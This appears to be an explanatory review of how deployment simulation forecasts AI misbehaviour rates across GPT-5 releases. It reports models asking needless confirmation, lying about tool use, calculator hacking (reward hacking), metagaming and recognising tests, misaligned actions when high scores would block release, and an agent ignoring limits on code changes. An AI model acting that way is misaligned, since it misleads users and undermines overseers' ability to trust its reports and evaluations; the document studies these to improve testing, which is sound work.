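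Even with those cases, the simulation alone was right five times, and Challenging Prompts alone was never right. If the two methods were equally accurate, a five-to-zero split in either direction would happen by chance about once in 16 times. Both methods missed a rise in disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Only four of the 13 large changes came from the update to GPT-5.4, the one with blinded forecasts. The simulation was right about all four.

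For small changes, neither method did much better than guessing. A developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large, so it is more useful to know how reliable the simulation is when it forecasts a large change. By the rounded rates in the paper, it forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the direction was right in ten of them. A developer who treated those 12 forecasts as alarms would have caught seven of the 13 changes that were actually that large. The other five alarms would have been for changes that were smaller or went the other way.

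### The size of the rates

Forecasting a rate is harder than forecasting its direction. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
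| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation forecast the increase almost exactly. This is good evidence that a comparison made without real users can detect a serious natural regression. But the simulation also forecast a slight fall in the rate of encouraging emotional reliance, which actually rose by a factor of two and a half.

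Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the simple assumption that every rate stays the same. The results did not support it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). For a forecast q and a behaviour found in K of N replies, the score was

loss = −[K ln q + (N − K) ln(1 − q)] / N,

which is lowest when q equals the observed rate. Three behaviours dominate the total. In ten-thousandths, the simulation's loss was larger than that of the no-change assumption by 10.0 for invented facts and 5.7 for calculator hacking, and smaller by 9.7 for lying about tools. The other 17 behaviours together added only 0.5. Without invented facts, the average would have favoured the simulation, so the result is better read as inconclusive than as a demonstration that the simulation adds nothing.

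The simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Assuming no change is bound to be accurate where rates change little, but it is useless as a test for regressions because it can never detect one.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of behaviour and release. But some behaviours are always far more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, their published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change. The typical error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5,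 so a forecast of 15 cases per 100,000 might correspond to an actual rate of 10.

They also forecast real rates from the Challenging Prompts results, using the relationship between the two in past releases. The simulation was closer to the real rates than these forecasts were for six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047). They advise against treating this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts from before the release, p was 0.13.

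Part of the forecasting error may be unavoidable, because the real rates keep changing. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more between weeks of the same release than between one release and the next. Changes to the system prompt during a release may explain some of the variation between weeks.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. The model opens its browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaves as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Users who think the model searched the web may trust an answer that has no source.

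Deployment simulation includes an automated search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody listed in advance. Williams and colleagues ran this search retrospectively on GPT-5.1's replies to GPT-5's conversations and concluded that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release. The search can find a fault that the older model didn't have because the new model writes the replies. But calculator hacking was the only new misalignment they knew of in these releases, and it was fairly common, so this result doesn't show how often the search would find rarer faults.

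For GPT-5.4 the forecast rate of calculator hacking was 21 times too low. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / actual = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / rate in real use).

The ratio between the two sets of conversations shows how much less accurate the forecast was because people talked to GPT-5.4 about different things or in different ways. The ratio between replay and real use measures the effect of the test environment.

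The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error among the 20 behaviours would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve users, a mismatch they have since corrected.

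Before releasing the candidate, a developer can have the incumbent replay its own conversations in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this test for GPT-5.5, with a median error of a factor of 1.2. That figure covers only disallowed content, so it doesn't show whether the simulation now reproduces faults that involve tools.

The card also forecasts changes by comparing simulations of the two versions, so that shared errors partly cancel. It predicts a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 40% in harmful replies about mental health. OpenAI flagged changes with a p-value below 0.1 and did not correct for multiple tests. With ten unchanged behaviours, that rule would produce one false alarm on average.

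OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A developer that wants a record of how accurate its forecasts are has to keep the old procedure and run it again after the release, even if a better one has replaced it.

### Generated scenarios and real traffic

Challenging Prompts is made of real messages, so its results are only indirect evidence about tools such as Bloom and Petri, which generate their scenarios. Like Challenging Prompts, these tools concentrate on situations likely to provoke a fault, and their results may be just as hard to translate into fault rates in real use. But they can also cover situations in which no earlier model has failed, and they can replace scenarios that every version passes.

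The study closest to a direct comparison is *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study from OpenAI. Fifteen models from four developers replied to 10,000 messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that already had Petri results, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

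This is encouraging for Petri, but it compares two tests and includes no real-world rates. The models also come from several developers and span a long period in which alignment scores generally improved, so the tests can agree simply because newer models score better on both. Sheahan and Carroll themselves suggest that Petri's overall score may partly reflect common faults, such as poor instruction following, rather than the rare and serious ones its scenarios are designed to provoke.

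Ranking similar models on one behaviour is harder. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models on each behaviour by their WildChat rates and again by their real rates, the average rank correlation was 0.57. A regression test has to distinguish between similar models, so 0.57 is probably a better guide than 0.973 to what a developer can expect.

No published study seems to have checked whether generated scenarios predict how real rates change between versions. OpenAI could check this against data it already holds by generating a Bloom suite for each of the 20 behaviours, running every suite on each pair of successive versions, and comparing the sign of D with the change in the behaviour's rate in real traffic.

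### When a model recognises the test

Another advantage of real conversations over invented ones is that models are less likely to take them for tests. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was facing an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer.

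| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics contest) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

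In every group of traditional tests, the detector labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests. Judging by its reasoning, it seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". As the AIME results show, recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested while answering. Recognising a mathematics exam also gives a model little reason to behave differently.

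Almost all of the 26.8% for scheming tests comes from one of the 15 sets of scenarios. That set, in which the model is invited to sabotage a safety evaluation, supplied more than half of the transcripts. The rate in the other 14 sets was about 2%. A developer can therefore reduce the problem considerably by finding and rewriting the scenarios that are easy to recognise as tests. None of these tests came from Bloom or Petri, so the figures don't show how recognisable generated scenarios are.

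For a regression test, the greatest danger is a difference in awareness between the two versions. Let a be the share of scenarios that a model recognises as tests. Then

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose that when the models don't recognise a test, the current model flatters users 4% of the time and the candidate 7%, and that when they do recognise one, both flatter users 1% of the time. If users' conversations never look like tests, the real regression is 3 percentage points.

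| Scenarios recognised by incumbent and candidate | Measured rates | Measured difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 3.7% and 6.4% | +2.7 |
| 60% and 60% | 2.2% and 3.4% | +1.2 |
| 10% and 60% | 3.7% and 3.4% | −0.3 |

Equal awareness shrinks the regression, much as an imperfect judge does. Unequal awareness can make it look like a small improvement.

In Bloom's four published tests of 16 models, Gupta and colleagues found recurring awareness of being tested only in Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4. Three of these belong to one generation of Claude, so anyone comparing them with an older Claude model could easily mistake a change in awareness for a change in behaviour. Opus 4.5's 0% rate of delusional sycophancy may reflect better behaviour with users, recognition of the test, or both.

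Bloom's judge can score how aware a model seems of being tested, and the developer can discard transcripts with high scores. Gupta and colleagues tried this when measuring Sonnet 4.5's tendency to favour itself. Removing transcripts that were unrealistic, invalid or showed awareness slightly raised the measured rate, as expected if awareness had been hiding the behaviour. When comparing two versions, the developer should remove the same scenarios for both. Otherwise the more aware version is scored only on the scenarios it didn't recognise as tests, while the other is scored on nearly all of them.

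Filtering works only if the model writes that it may be in a test. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of alignment-test samples in which its reasoning model o3 mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during capabilities training, before any safety training. A candidate may therefore recognise more tests than the incumbent even if nobody trained it on such tests.

Later training made some of these remarks less common. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% by the time of release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model behaves well for good reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. In the second case, a filter would remove almost nothing, and the test would still overstate how well the model behaves with users.

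But awareness doesn't always make a model look better. In another scenario, where o3 learns that a high score will prevent its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A developer therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that every aware model is worse than it seems.

The simulation avoids most of the obvious signs of a test, but small ones remain. A reply to Williams and colleagues' forum post attributes some of the models' remaining awareness of being tested to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it. Such surprises also make models suspicious in real use.

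### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Giving an untested candidate model access to the live systems would risk the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses while GPT-5.5 did the work, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To make the responses realistic, they gave GPT-5.4 the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. This judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material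 and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, about what guessing would produce.

That result shows only that GPT-5.4 could not detect the difference. A stronger model or the candidate itself might detect it. More relevant evidence is that GPT-5.4's rates of misaligned behaviour in simulation were close to its real rates in the same kind of work.

OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-5.5 and estimated that the new model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several respects, nearly always at low severity. Its researchers grouped the flagged sessions and traced much of the increase to specific behaviours. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question. Developers can act on such findings before release, for instance by writing a test for each behaviour.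 OpenAI has not published a comparison of these estimates with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release.

### What past conversations leave out

Privacy limits which conversations a developer can replay. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details. For the ChatGPT forecasts, it also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts would miss a regression that occurs only with uploaded documents. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI warns that removing personal details may cause the judge to report invented facts where there are none, and may do so at different rates for the two versions.

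Past conversations also can't show how people will use a new feature. If the candidate is the first version that can make phone calls, nobody has asked the incumbent to make one. Generated scenarios have a clear advantage here because a developer can describe the feature and have a model invent situations where it might go wrong.

The replay also tests only one reply, which follows a conversation that the incumbent helped to write. A candidate that gradually makes a lonely user dependent on it would also have influenced the earlier messages, and the replay doesn't capture that influence. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, but they don't report those results separately for each behaviour.

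Pre-release comparisons also cannot reliably detect very rare harms. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues set a higher limit for new kinds of misalignment in real traffic, assuming that their search would find any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times among GPT-5.4's 700,000 conversations. The search found none, so under that assumption a new behaviour more common than about one in 35,000 conversations is unlikely.

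### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's recent conversations, but anyone can use WildChat, a dataset of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. The conversations are now old, and many are short. In the sample that Sheahan and Carroll used, about two-thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

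Even so, old public conversations are useful. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The rates of unwanted behavior forecast from these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat rates correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, which is significantly better than chance but too unreliable to decide a release. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in real use, so old conversations can reveal a new fault.

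Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which makes some kinds of dishonesty harder to judge. For these behaviours, hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where the judge must know what the model was unsure about to tell that the reply hid it.

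WildChat is a much poorer guide to behaviours that involve tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six such behaviours as for the rest. The exact ratio is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight kinds of misalignment, which include those six. Larger errors for these behaviours are still plausible, since people in 2023 rarely asked a chatbot to work through a long task with tools. To compare two coding agents, an outside tester would need a public collection of agents' work, checked against real use in the same way.
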